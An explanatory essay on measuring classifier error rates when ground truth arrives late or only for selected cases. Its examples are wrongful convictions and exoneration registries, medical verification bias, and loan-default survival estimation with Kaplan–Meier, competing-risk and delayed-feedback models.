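# Evaluating high-stakes classifiers when ground truth arrives late and selectively

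## Error rates when the truth is late and incomplete

A classifier is any person, institution or program that sorts cases into classes. Juries sort defendants into guilty and not guilty, doctors sort patients into ill and well, and banks (or their scoring software) sort loan applicants into those who will repay and those who will default. An evaluator measures how often a classifier is wrong by comparing its decisions with the ground truth, which is the correct class for each case. This is easy for a spam filter, because someone can read a thousand messages and count the mistakes. Evaluators can rarely do the same for courts, hospitals and lenders, because the truth about their cases often emerges years after the decision, and in many cases never does. When a later finding is available, such as an autopsy, a DNA result or a default, people agree to treat it as the truth and call it a reference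 standard, though it can itself be wrong.

Several disciplines encountered this problem separately and named it differently. Medical statisticians use the term verification bias for the error that comes from computing a test's accuracy only from patients sent for a definitive check. Machine-learning researchers use the term selective labels for outcomes that are visible only in cases that received a certain decision. The standard example is the bail decision in *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), where a defendant can fail to return to court only if a judge has released them. Online advertisers, who wait for clicks to turn into purchases, use the term delayed feedback.

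### One table, three error rates

The "positive" class is by convention the one the classifier is meant to detect, such as guilt, illness or future default. A hypothetical court tries 15,000 defendants and convicts 10,000 of them.

| | Truly guilty | Truly innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted (positive decision) | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Acquitted (negative decision) | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
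| Total | 12,500 | 2,500 | 15,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier labeled positive, 500 of 2,500, or 20%. Specificity is one minus this rate, or 80%. The miss rate is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier labeled negative, 3,000 of 12,500, or 24%. Sensitivity is one minus the miss rate, or 76%. The false discovery rate is the share of positive decisions that are wrong, 500 of 10,000, or 5%.

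The same 500 people are one in five of the innocent defendants and one in twenty of the convicts. The first figure matters to an innocent person awaiting trial, and the second to a reformer who wants to know what share of prisoners are innocent. People often confuse the two, and the gap between them depends on the mix of guilty and innocent defendants. Suppose the court kept its 20% false positive rate and its 24% miss rate, but police brought it 2,500 guilty and 12,500 innocent defendants. It would convict 1,900 of the guilty and 2,500 of the innocent, for a false discovery rate of 57%.

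The rates also require different evidence. Computing the false discovery rate requires knowing the truth about every convict, but nothing about the acquitted. The denominator of the false positive rate is all innocent defendants, including the 2,000 whom the court acquitted, and computing the miss rate requires counting the 3,000 guilty people who went free. A list of exonerations therefore helps estimate the false discovery rate, but even a complete list would not be enough to compute either of the other two.

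### What the record shows of the errors

In practice nobody sees the 500. Evaluators see the errors that have come to light so far, and for a cohort (cases decided in the same period and followed together) that number is a product:

share seen to be wrong by date t = true share wrong × chance that an error is ever found × chance that it is found by t, given that it is ever found

The last two factors together make up the discovery probability, the chance that an error has come to light and entered the record by a given date. Suppose that 40% of the court's wrongful convictions will eventually come to light, half of those within eight years. Then 200 of the 500 errors will eventually be recorded, 100 of them by year eight. At that point the recorded error rate is 1%, while the true rate is 5%. Of the 400 errors missing from the record, 100 will be added later and 300 never will, so waiting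 longer would raise the recorded rate only to 2%.

Machine-learning researchers use the same identity, without the time element, for data in which some positive cases are labelled and no other cases are. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, write it as the true share of positives times the "label frequency", the fraction of positives that get a label. Medical records are one of their examples. A chart lists the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but seldom the ones a patient does not have, and diabetes in particular often goes undiagnosed, so a missing label can mean that the patient is healthy or that the illness was missed. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that the label frequency cannot be identified from the data without further assumptions, because few labels may mean few positives or poor labelling. A recorded error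 rate of 1% fits a true rate of 1% with every error found, 5% with a fifth found, or 10% with a tenth found. If the recorded errors are all genuine, the true rate is at least the recorded rate.

In 2006 Justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%, a well-known figure that mistakes a lower bound for the rate. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) reports that the figure was calculated by dividing known exonerations, nearly all from a small subset of murder and rape cases, by all felony convictions, including those for car theft and tax evasion. This calculation gives the true rate only if the discovery probability is 100%. The paper also notes that about 95% of felony convictions follow plea bargains, entered in routine proceedings without any presentation of evidence, and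 that few of these are ever reviewed. The discovery probability must therefore be close to zero for most of the convictions in the denominator.

Incomplete discovery of errors distorts comparisons between groups as much as it distorts the error rates themselves. Suppose two groups of 10,000 convicts each contain 500 innocent people, so courts err equally often in both. If the probability of discovering an error is 40% in one group and 10% in the other, the record will show 200 errors against 50, and the first group's error rate will look four times as high. The first group might have better lawyers, more surviving evidence, or more attention from journalists. Death sentences are an extreme real example. Gross and colleagues report that they make up less than a tenth of 1% of American prison sentences but accounted for about 12% of known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012, a disproportion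 of more than 130 to 1. They think a major reason is the far greater attention that capital cases receive. We cannot tell from the counts alone how much of the disproportion comes from more searching and how much from more error.

Comparing cohorts of different ages is misleading in the same way. If only a tenth of the errors that are eventually discovered come to light within two years, a two-year-old cohort with a true error rate of 5% has an observed rate of 0.2%, compared with 1% for the eight-year-old cohort, so the court seems to have improved.

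### Delay

Censoring means ending observation of a case before its outcome could appear. An evaluator who stops collecting data on a given day censors every case whose outcome is not yet known. Outcomes can take years to appear. The National Registry of Exonerations' *April 2025 newsletter* (2025) counts 147 exonerations in 2024, of people who had lost an average of 13.5 years to wrongful imprisonment. It also reports 49 exonerations from earlier years that the registry had only just added, so there can be a further delay between an exoneration and its recording.

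The usual remedy is to model whether something will ever happen separately from whether it has happened yet. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) does this for advertising, extending a 2014 model by Olivier Chapelle. Each click has a hidden variable that equals one if the user will eventually buy. If a user hasn't bought anything three days after a click, they may buy later or never, and the model uses the time elapsed to estimate how likely each is. Chapelle assumed that delays follow an exponential curve. Yoshikawa and Imai estimate the curve's shape from the data instead, because real delays often aren't exponential.

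The method can recover the true rate for purchases because the seller eventually records every sale. Many wrongful convictions, however, are never discovered. In the invented court, a perfect model of delay would predict the 2% plateau but would not show that the true rate is 5%.

### Selection

The remaining gap comes from selection. Only some cases are checked, for reasons that may be related to their true labels. How much this distorts the estimated error rates depends on whether those reasons are recorded.

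Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, 500 with high incomes and 500 with low incomes. It approves 450 of the high-income applicants, of whom 18 default (4%), and 150 of the low-income applicants, of whom 30 default (20%). The default rate among all approved borrowers is 48 in 600, or 8%. If approval depended only on income, the refused applicants in each group would have defaulted at the same rate as the approved ones. Lending to everyone would then have produced 20 defaults in the high-income group and 100 in the low-income group, a rate of 12%. This calculation corrects for selection by using income, which the bank has on file for every applicant.

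Suppose the loan officers also noticed how applicants answered questions, didn't record it, and were good judges, so that the 350 low-income applicants they refused would have defaulted at a rate of 40%. The true figure is then 190 defaults in 1,000, or 19%, but the bank's files are unchanged. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls such unrecorded considerations "intangibles". According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), an analyst could adjust for both recorded and unrecorded features if they had them, but not for a feature that nobody observed.

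The 12% figure depends on the assumption that outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that among cases with the same recorded features, checked and unchecked cases have the same outcomes on average. The name is misleading, because the bank's approvals were not random. The term goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin, who required that the probability of the observed pattern of gaps be the same whatever the missing values are. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that later authors had used the term inconsistently, some for a condition on the gaps that actually occurred and others for a condition on every pattern that might have occurred. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) notes that Rubin's assumption is untestable. This is true of either version, because the outcomes that could refute the assumption are missing.

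More data of the same kind do not help either. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which all members of a population have the same recorded features, outcomes are visible for a quarter of them, and half of the visible outcomes are positive. Always predicting "positive" and always predicting "negative" are each wrong on half of the visible outcomes, however many records accumulate. If every hidden case is negative, the first rule is wrong for 87.5% of the population and the second for 12.5%. If every hidden case is positive, the error rates are reversed.

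The kind of selection determines which error rates are biased and in which direction. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 75% and a true false discovery rate of 25%. When outcomes were missing at random, estimates from the visible cases were correct. When selection depended on the features and hard cases were more likely to be visible, sensitivity and specificity appeared to be 63% and the false discovery rate 37%. When easy cases were more likely to be visible, the model looked better than it was. In another run, selection depended on the true class, and truly positive cases were half as likely as truly negative ones to have a visible outcome. The estimates of sensitivity and specificity were correct, since each is calculated within a single true class, but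 the false discovery rate appeared to be 39%. Weighting each visible case by the inverse of its probability of being visible corrected all of the biased estimates. However, the simulation provided the exact probabilities, which a hospital would have to estimate.

Selection on unrecorded information can even reverse a relationship. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which patients would need a stent or bypass. Only patients whom doctors had sent for catheterization, an invasive examination of the arteries, could provide labels. Each model's score was the probability that it ranked a random ill patient above a random well one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterized patients but 0.381 to 0.478,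 worse than guessing, among untested patients. The researchers' explanation is that a patient with a normal-looking electrocardiogram gets the invasive test only if something else, such as symptoms, worries the doctor. Among tested patients, a normal electrocardiogram is therefore associated with disease, and the models learned that association.

Untested patients have no diagnosis on file, so Schubert and colleagues judged the models on them by a different outcome, major cardiac events within 30 days. This makes the comparison with tested patients imperfect. But the change of outcome alone would not explain why models trained on heart attacks that show clearly on the trace still ranked untested patients well (0.680 to 0.709), while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the trace normal, scored 0.310.

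### Which errors each field reveals

Fields differ in which cell of the two-by-two table eventually comes to light.

| Field | Positive decision | Source of later truth | Errors that surface | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trials | Conviction | Exoneration | Some wrongful convictions (false positives) | Nearly all wrongful acquittals (misses) |
| Diagnosis | "Ill" | Autopsy, later illness | Missed illness among patients who die or fall ill again (misses) | Most treatment of illness that was not there (false positives); missed illness that clears up |
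| Lending | Refusal, as a likely defaulter | Repayment records | Defaults among approved borrowers (misses) | Refused applicants who would have repaid (false positives) |
| Bail | Detention, as a likely absconder or offender | Court and arrest records | Misconduct among released defendants (misses) | Detained defendants who would have behaved (false positives) |

Courts are the exception in the table. A bank that refuses a loan can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid it. Guilt, however, is a fact before the trial begins, so a conviction can still be checked afterward if someone has a reason to investigate. Prisoners have a reason to challenge their convictions, but hardly anyone has a reason to reopen an acquittal, and the law may forbid it. According to *Adjudication Error, Finality, and Asymmetry in the Criminal Law* (2015), most criminal justice systems reach a point after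 which they allow no further correction. The paper argues for seeking to correct both kinds of error, with some preference for correcting wrongful convictions.

D'Amour observes that in lending, the errors a lender can see mostly cost it money, while the errors it can't see mostly hurt applicants. A bank that tunes its rules to the visible errors will therefore tend to refuse too many people.

Even a cell of the confusion matrix that can be counted may not yield a familiar error rate. A German bank whose records appear in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 (4.2%) ended in default. The bank's miss rate is the share of all would-be defaulters it approved, so it also depends on how many of the 5,780 rejected applicants would have defaulted. The miss rate is 2.8% if all of them would have defaulted and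 100% if none would have. The false positive rate is zero in the first case and 60% in the second. Both extremes are implausible, since the bank refused the people it judged most likely to default, but the true rates cannot be determined from its repayment records.

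## Loan defaults: correcting for outcomes that have not yet arrived

Lenders eventually learn how nearly all of their loans turn out, since a borrower either repays or stops paying. Approved loans therefore show the effect of delay without the selection problem that refused applicants create. But a mortgage can run for 30 years, and a lender can't wait that long to find out whether its approval rules work.

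### What counts as a default

Whether a loan counts as in default depends partly on a conventional cutoff for late payment. The bank capital rules on the UK's legislation website, *Capital Requirements*, treat a borrower as in default if the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely unless it seizes collateral, or if the borrower is more than 90 days late on a material debt. Supervisors may extend the 90-day limit to 180 days for loans secured on homes. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Definition of Default* uses the same two tests, with a 90-day limit.

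Other users set different thresholds. Lautier, Pozdnyakov and Yan (2022), in *On the Convergence of Credit Risk in Current Consumer Automobile Loans*, count a car loan as defaulted after three consecutive missed payments. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from American lenders, publishes the share of its lending that has become 180 days late. A lower threshold produces labels sooner but counts more good borrowers as bad, because borrowers who are 30 days late often catch up.

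An evaluator must also choose a performance window, the period within which a default counts. Under a two-year window, a loan that defaults in month 25 is classed as good. *RiskRatio*, a comparison tool from the credit-score company VantageScore, offers windows of 6, 12 and 24 months and default thresholds from 30 to more than 120 days late. A Federal Reserve (2024) study of car loans measures whether the borrower fell behind within two years of taking out the loan.

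### Default curves by cohort

Lenders call a cohort of loans a vintage. A vintage's default curve shows the share of its loans that have defaulted by each age. The curve never falls, and its slope is the pace of new defaults. Curves for recent vintages stop early, so a fair comparison uses the same age for every vintage. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) does this for Fannie Mae mortgages, using a 24-month window that opens when each loan is a year old. The default rate was 1.3% for loans made in 2004 and 9.8% for loans made in 2007, a difference that loan age can't explain.

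Age does affect the next table, which is from Fannie Mae's *Statistical Summary Tables* (2026) and shows each vintage as of June 2026.

| Year of loan | Share of lending that reached 180 days late | Loans prepaid | Loans still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 13.6% | 86% | 3% |
| 2020 | 1.2% | 37% | 63% |
| 2022 | 1.9% | 20% | 79% |
| 2023 | 1.0% | 29% | 70% |
| 2024 | 0.5% | 20% | 80% |
| 2025 | 0.1% | 8% | 91% |

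From 2022 onward, the default rate falls with each vintage. This would happen even if all four were equally risky, because each has had one year less to default than the one before. The 2022 and 2020 vintages are easier to compare, because the 2022 loans have defaulted more often despite having had two years less to do so. They have therefore performed worse so far.

Default risk usually varies over a loan's life. Lautier and colleagues describe a pattern familiar to analysts of car loans, in which cumulative defaults climb in the early months and then flatten, for risky and safe borrowers alike. They studied 58,118 used-car loans with terms of about six years, from pools that began paying investors in 2017. Subprime borrowers who were still paying after 42 to 48 months were no more likely to default in a given month than the safest borrowers. Mortgage risk also depends on the loan's age.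 In *Semi-structured multi-state delinquency model for mortgage default* (2026), borrowers in the early stage of delinquency were most likely to catch up, and also most likely to fall further behind, when the loan was young. Both probabilities dropped sharply after about 20 months.

Published delinquency rates usually measure the share of outstanding loans that are late on a given day. For example, the housing regulator FHFA counted 0.59% of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac mortgages as at least 90 days late at the end of March 2026. This kind of rate depends on both how many loans become late and how long they stay late. If 100 loans fall behind each month and each takes six months to resolve, 600 are late at any time. If each takes nine months, 900 are late, even though the same number fall behind each month.

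The New York Fed's *Auto Loan Delinquency Revs Up as Car Prices Stress Budgets* (2024) reported that American car loans opened in 2022 and 2023 were performing worse than older ones. The share of car loans at least 60 days late then reached 1.68% in the third quarter of 2025, the highest since 2008. Cheney, Hunt and colleagues (2026) agree in *Do Recent Auto Loan Delinquency Rates Overstate Borrower Distress?* that the 2022 and 2023 loans were riskier. But they found that the rate at which subprime borrowers first became delinquent had been fairly stable since late 2022. Most of the rise came from loans that stayed delinquent for longer before the lender wrote them off or repossessed the car.

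### How a growing loan book hides defaults

The hazard is the chance that a loan still being repaid at the start of a year defaults during that year. Suppose a lender's hazards are 2% in the first year, 3% in the second and 2% in the third, with no defaults after that. The share of loans in a cohort that do not default in any of the three years is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.932, so 6.8% eventually default.

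The lender has doubled its business every year and now has 1,000 three-year-old loans, 2,000 two-year-old loans and 4,000 one-year-old loans. The oldest group has had 68 defaults (6.8%), the middle group 99 (4.9%) and the youngest 80 (2%). That makes 247 defaults among 7,000 loans, or 3.5%, about half the true rate. Faster growth would lower this figure further, because more of the loans would be recent. If the lender stopped lending today, its default rate would rise to 5.8% in a year and 6.8% in two, with the same borrowers and approval rules.

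The bias carries over to any scoring model that learns from such data. Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, trained default classifiers on 13 year-end snapshots of Freddie Mac mortgages from 2006 to 2018, counting every loan that had not yet defaulted as good. The predicted default rates for the six youngest vintages were lower than the rates later observed, with a median error of 66% for the 2006–2012 snapshots and 59% for 2013–2018.

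### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

The 4,000 youngest loans provide a good deal of information about the first year of a loan's life but none about the second. The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses each loan for exactly the years in which the lender observed it. For each year of age, it divides the number of defaults by the number of loans at risk, meaning those under observation and not yet in default when the year began.

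| Year of loan's life | Loans at risk | Defaults | Estimated hazard | Share surviving so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7,000 | 140 | 2% | 98.0% |
| Second | 2,940 | 88 | 3% | 95.1% |
| Third | 951 | 19 | 2% | 93.2% |

All 7,000 loans were at risk in the first year, and 140 defaulted. Another 3,920 are only one year old, so they then leave the calculation without counting as either good or bad. That leaves 2,940 loans at risk in the second year. Of these, 88 defaulted and 1,901 are only two years old, which leaves 951 for the third year. If d is the number of defaults at age s and n is the number of loans at risk, the estimated survival to age t is the product of (1 − d/n) over all ages s up to t. Here it is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.98, which gives the correct default rate of 6.8%.

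The three-year-old loans alone would also have given an estimate of 6.8%, but based on 68 defaults instead of 247. The usual standard error is 0.80 percentage points for those loans alone and 0.55 for the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Including the younger loans reduces the standard error about as much as doubling the number of three-year-old loans would.

The same method works for loans that come under observation late. Lautier and colleagues could observe each car loan only from the month its pool began reporting, when some loans were already more than a year old. Loans that had defaulted before then never appeared in their data. They therefore counted a loan as at risk only from the age at which they first observed it. Counting it from origination would have added months in which a default could not have been recorded, which would have lowered the hazard estimates for early ages.

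The estimator requires that loans that leave the calculation would have had the same later hazards as loans that stay. Here loans leave because they are young, so the assumption is that recent borrowers will default in their second and third years at the same rates as earlier borrowers did. The lender can't check this against its records until those years have passed.

### Early repayment

A borrower who sells the house or refinances pays off the mortgage and can no longer default on it. Early repayment is a very common competing event. Fannie Mae lists 72% of the 58 million loans in its tables as prepaid.

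Suppose that 20% of the loans active at the start of each year are repaid early, while the default hazards stay at 2%, 3% and 2%. Of 1,000 loans, 20 default in the first year and 200 are repaid, which leaves 780. In the second year, 23 default and 156 are repaid, which leaves 601. Another 12 default in the third year, for a total of 55 defaults, or 5.5% of the original loans.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator would still give 6.8% if the analyst recorded repaid loans as if observation had stopped, because the method treats them as if they could still default. For a lender forecasting its losses, the right calculation is the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which multiplies each year's default hazard by the share of loans that have neither defaulted nor been repaid by the start of that year, and adds the results: (1 × 2%) + (0.78 × 3%) + (0.601 × 2%) = 5.5%.

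The 6.8% figure applies to a hypothetical case in which nobody can repay early, and even then it is correct only if the borrowers who left were as risky as those who stayed, which is often untrue. Yin and colleagues found that borrowers who refinanced through HARP, a federal relief program that followed the housing crash, went on to default at 0.29 times the rate of comparable borrowers who kept their old loans. The program accepted only borrowers who were up to date with their payments, and it may also have helped them stay that way.

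Early repayment also complicates the simple performance window. If interest rates fell and 40% of borrowers repaid each year, the three-year default rate in the example would drop from 5.5% to 4.4%, even though every default hazard stayed the same. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* notes that the standard label counts prepaid loans as non-defaults, so the mix of loans in the "good" class changes with the refinancing market.

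### Borrowers who will never default

Ordinary survival models assume that everyone experiences the event if observed for long enough. This is reasonable for death but, as *The zero-inflated cure rate regression model* (2015) points out, most borrowers never become delinquent at all. Joseph Berkson and Robert Gage proposed a remedy, now known as a cure model because its first users were studying patients. If p is the share of borrowers who will ever default, the share not in default at age t is

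S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S₀(t)

where S₀ is the survival curve of those who will default eventually. The curve levels off at 1 − p instead of falling to zero.

The share of borrowers who will ever default, p, is hard to estimate before the curve has leveled off. Suppose eventual defaulters default at a constant rate. If 2.0% of a cohort has defaulted after one year and 3.6% after two, new defaults in the second year were 80% of those in the first. Assuming that decline continues, the model estimates p at 10%. With two more defaults per thousand loans by the end of the second year, the total is 3.8%, the ratio is 90%, and the estimate of p doubles to 20%. The predicted three-year default rate rises only from 4.9% to 5.4%, which is why Yin and colleagues estimate default by a fixed age instead of p. They cite the statistician William Meeker's 1987 warning that estimates of p are imprecise until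 about 80% of the eventual failures have happened. According to *A presmoothing approach for estimation in semiparametric mixture cure models* (2020), a wrong model of when the event occurs also biases the estimate of who will experience it.

### Delayed feedback models

Olivier Chapelle's 2014 model of online purchases has the same structure, applied case by case. Each case has its own chance p that the outcome will ever occur and its own rate λ at which it arrives, and both depend on recorded features. Translated to loans, a default at age d contributes p × λe^(−λd) to the likelihood, the probability of the data under the model. A loan with no default by age a contributes

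(1 − p) + p × e^(−λa)

because either the borrower will never default or the default is still to come. Fitting the model means choosing the dependence of p and λ on the features so that the whole set of observations is as probable as possible.

The fitted model can also be used to estimate the chance that a loan with no default so far will default later. Suppose a borrower has p = 10%, and each year 80% of the remaining eventual defaulters get through without defaulting. After one year without default, the chance of an eventual default is 0.08/0.98, or 8.2%. After five years it is 3.5%, and after ten it is 1.2%. A loan with one clean year is therefore only slightly more likely to be good than a new loan, while one with ten clean years is almost certainly good.

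After Yoshikawa and Imai relaxed the exponential assumption, much of the work in advertising turned to models that retrain continuously. Designers of these models must decide how long to wait before provisionally labeling a click as a non-purchase. Recent papers extend the problem. *TWICE* (2026) treats very long purchase delays as a problem of two clocks and two time windows. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) covers feedback that arrives in stages, and *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) predicts how much customers will spend.

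The old model works well on mortgages. In a test by Yin and colleagues, it cut the median error for young vintages from 66% to 38% in 2006–2012 and from 59% to 23% in 2013–2018. A 2021 successor designed for streams of advertising clicks cut the error only to 56% and 53%. They also tried a cruder correction, which treats each loan without a default as unlabeled and takes the label frequency from its cohort's maturity, the share of eventual defaults that should have appeared by that age. Its errors were 49% and 26%.

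They regard these mortgage results as exploratory because they added many of the comparisons after seeing data. They then preregistered a plan and repeated the maturity correction on 1.4 million small-business loans and 3.9 million federal civil cases, where the delayed outcome was a settlement. Compared with using uncorrected labels, the correction cut the error of predicted cohort rates by 73% on the loans and 91% on the court cases. Uncorrected labels are a weak baseline, but the gain is too large to dismiss.

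### Short windows and long ones

A lender can avoid modeling delay by choosing a window and keeping only loans at least that old. With a one-year window, the lender in the example can use all 7,000 loans, including last year's, but counts only 29% of the defaults that will occur. A model trained on those labels learns to identify borrowers who default quickly, who may differ from those who default in the third year. With a three-year window, the labels are complete, but only 1,000 loans qualify. The lender made those loans in an earlier economy and probably used an earlier scoring model, which approved a different mix of borrowers.

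Training only on old, complete labels can produce larger errors than training on incomplete ones. When Yin and colleagues used only vintages with a full seven years of history, the median error was 78% in 2006–2012 and 116% in 2013–2018, compared with 66% and 59% for the uncorrected, incomplete labels. An error above 100% must be an overestimate. At the end of 2013, the newest loans with seven years of history dated from 2006, so the classifier predicted that new borrowers would default like those of the housing bubble. In 2013–2018 it still ranked borrowers within the recent vintages better than the classifier trained on incomplete labels (0.777 against 0.739, where guessing scores 0.5), but in the crisis years it ranked them worse (0.735 against 0.810).

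Some software picks the window automatically, extending it into the past until older data look different from newer data. Yin and colleagues proved that such rules fail when labels are incomplete, and that failure becomes more likely with more data. The youngest cohort always has fewer defaults than the next one, so with enough loans the rule detects the difference, treats it as a change in borrowers and keeps only the youngest cohort, which is the most misleading. On mortgages, one such rule's error rose to 90% as the sample grew.

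Weighting loans by maturity removes this fault. In the example, one-year-old loans have had 29.2% of their eventual defaults, two-year-old loans 72.2% and three-year-old loans all of them. The 7,000 loans therefore count as (4,000 × 0.292) + (2,000 × 0.722) + 1,000 = 3,612 complete loans, and 247 defaults out of 3,612 is 6.8%. With this weighting, the rule's error on mortgages fell to 50%, which is still large because the weights came from older loans.

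### When old loans mislead about new ones

Every correction so far fills in the missing years of young loans using the default rates of older ones. A recession makes this unreliable because it hits all cohorts in the same calendar year but at different ages. Suppose one begins tomorrow and doubles every default hazard for a year. The one-year-old loans will face a second-year hazard of 6% instead of 3%, and 9.7% of that cohort will eventually default. For the two-year-old cohort, the figure will be 8.7%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate for both was 6.8%, which is too low even though the data were accurate.

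Mortgage default rates changed tenfold during the 2008 housing crisis, while the most exposed vintages were still young. Yin and colleagues fitted a model with separate hazards for default and early repayment that also used house prices, unemployment and other economic conditions. For 2006–2012, the median error was 51% when they held those conditions at their average for the previous 12 months, as a forecaster might, and 15% when they used the conditions that actually followed. Most of the error therefore came from not knowing future economic conditions, which no correction to the labels can provide. After 2012 the corresponding errors were 17% and 14%. In the later test on small-business loans and civil cases, however, adjusting for economic variables made the forecasts worse.

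Defaults can also come sooner without becoming more numerous. Suppose the newest cohort has yearly hazards of 3%, 2% and 2%. It has lost 3% after one year but will still lose 6.8% in total. The chain ladder, insurers' standard method, multiplies a young cohort's total so far by the growth in older cohorts' totals from the same age. Those totals grew from 2.0% to 6.8%, so the method predicts 10.3%. Combining the new first-year hazard with the old second- and third-year hazards gives 7.8%. Both methods wrongly predict that the newest cohort will have more defaults than the older ones.

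The shape of the young cohort's default curve can in principle show whether its defaults are merely arriving faster, but the early part of the curve contains very little information about this. Yin and colleagues calculate that, for one typical timing curve and a cohort observed for two of seven years, a lender that doesn't know how fast the cohort's defaults arrive needs 58 times as much data as one that does to reach the same precision.

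Lenders can change the timing of defaults. Cheney and colleagues report that about 3.5% of subprime car loans received an extension in 2025, up about one percentage point from three years earlier. An extension typically moves missed payments to the end of the loan, which can make a late borrower current again and postpone a default that still happens. In the mortgage records that Yin and colleagues used, a loan's age restarted at zero whenever the lender changed its terms, so some later defaults appeared to have happened at a young age, before the snapshot date. When the researchers counted age from the first payment instead, the chain ladder's median error in the crisis years rose from 44% to 59%.

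## Exoneration registries: what they count and what they miss

A wrongful conviction comes to light only when someone reopens a closed case and wins, unlike a missed loan payment, which a lender records automatically. The longest list of such cases is the National Registry of Exonerations, run by researchers at three American universities. It aims to cover every known exoneration in the United States since 1989. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (Toglia, Helm and colleagues, 2026) puts the registry's total at 3,797.

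The National Registry of Exonerations' *Interpreting Registry Data* lists the rules for inclusion. A court or official must have freed the person from every consequence of the conviction. A formal declaration of innocence is enough. A full pardon, an acquittal or a dismissal of all related charges counts only if new evidence of innocence had already emerged, though that evidence need not be the stated reason for the decision.

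These rules can admit guilty people, because a prosecutor may drop charges when an old case becomes too weak to retry. They also leave out innocent people who accept a deal. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes Kerry Max Cook, who had twice been sentenced to death in Texas and pleaded guilty in 1999 in exchange for release. Two months later DNA linked another man to the victim's underwear, but Cook did not count as exonerated until a court threw out his conviction in 2024. Outside the Registry, people use "exoneration" more loosely. NYU School of Law's *Exoneration Common Usage Unintended Consequences* (2026) notes that the term has no universal definition and discusses a district attorney's office that conceded relief to people who were not always innocent.

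### From error to entry

A wrongful conviction reaches the Registry only if somebody contests it, which is rarely worth the trouble after a short sentence. Nearly all felony convictions come from guilty pleas, yet *Frequency and Predictors of False Conviction* (Gross and O'Brien, 2008) reports that only 20 of 340 people exonerated from 1989 to 2003 had pleaded guilty, and all 20 had faced death or life imprisonment.

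Evidence also has to survive. Most innocence investigations in rape cases end without a result because nobody can find biological material to test. Virginia's later DNA tests of old cases were possible only because its crime laboratory happened to have kept samples.

Then a lawyer, an innocence organization or a conviction integrity unit (a team of prosecutors that re-examines old convictions) has to take the case. Innocence organizations and conviction integrity units took part in 93 of the 147 exonerations that the National Registry of Exonerations first reported for 2024. The number of exonerations without their help has stayed roughly level since 1989, while the total has grown. All 15 of Pennsylvania's exonerations in 2024 came from Philadelphia, whose conviction integrity unit worked on eight of them.

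A court or official must also agree. American appeal courts mostly check whether the trial followed the rules and seldom reconsider the facts. Toglia and colleagues report that only 28 of the first 200 people exonerated by DNA evidence had won any relief on appeal, so the appeal courts' miss rate in this group was 86%. The rate for all innocent appellants is probably lower, because those who won early did not need a DNA test. Finally, the Registry's staff have to learn of the case.

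Disadvantages at each step multiply. Suppose an innocent person convicted of murder has an 80% chance of getting through each of the five steps, and an innocent person convicted of theft has a 40% chance. The chance that the error is discovered is then 0.8⁵, or 33%, for murder and 0.4⁵, or 1%, for theft. The recorded error rate for murder would be 32 times as high even if courts made mistakes equally often for both crimes.

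### Crimes and delays

Gross, Possley and colleagues (2022), in *Race and Wrongful Convictions in the United States 2022*, break down the first 3,200 exonerations.

| Crime | Exonerations | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 1,167 | 55% | 32% |
| Drug crimes | 554 | 69% | 16% |
| Sexual assault | 350 | 59% | 33% |
| Child sex abuse | 310 | 28% | 60% |
| Robbery | 151 | 64% | 19% |
| Other violent crimes | 342 | 39% | 42% |
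| White-collar crimes | 77 | 10% | 79% |
| Other non-violent crimes | 249 | 52% | 28% |
| All | 3,200 | 53% | 33% |

Murder and sexual assault make up 47% of this list. Gross and O'Brien estimate that murder and rape account for about 2% of felony convictions, so a conviction for one of these crimes is roughly 40 times as likely as any other felony conviction to end in a recorded exoneration. They expect far more wrongful convictions for robbery than for rape, because strangers commit several times as many robberies as rapes and robbery victims often get a worse look at the attacker. But robbers seldom leave DNA that could clear someone wrongly convicted. Antonio Beaver spent more than ten years in prison for a robbery in St. Louis, and DNA cleared him only because the real robber had bled in the stolen car.

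The average delay from conviction to exoneration was 11.6 years in the 2022 data. This average understates how long errors take to surface, because it includes only exonerations that have already happened. For example, it includes a person convicted in 2015 only if they were exonerated within seven years.

Late additions to the Registry also distort comparisons between years. The Registry's annual report of April 2026 lists 97 exonerations for 2025, the lowest figure in any annual report since the one for 2013. It also raises the 2024 count from 147 to 158. The first published counts, 147 and 97, give a fall of 34%. Comparing 97 with the revised 158 gives a fall of 39%, but the 2024 count has had an extra year to grow. If the 2025 count grows by the same proportion, it will reach about 104.

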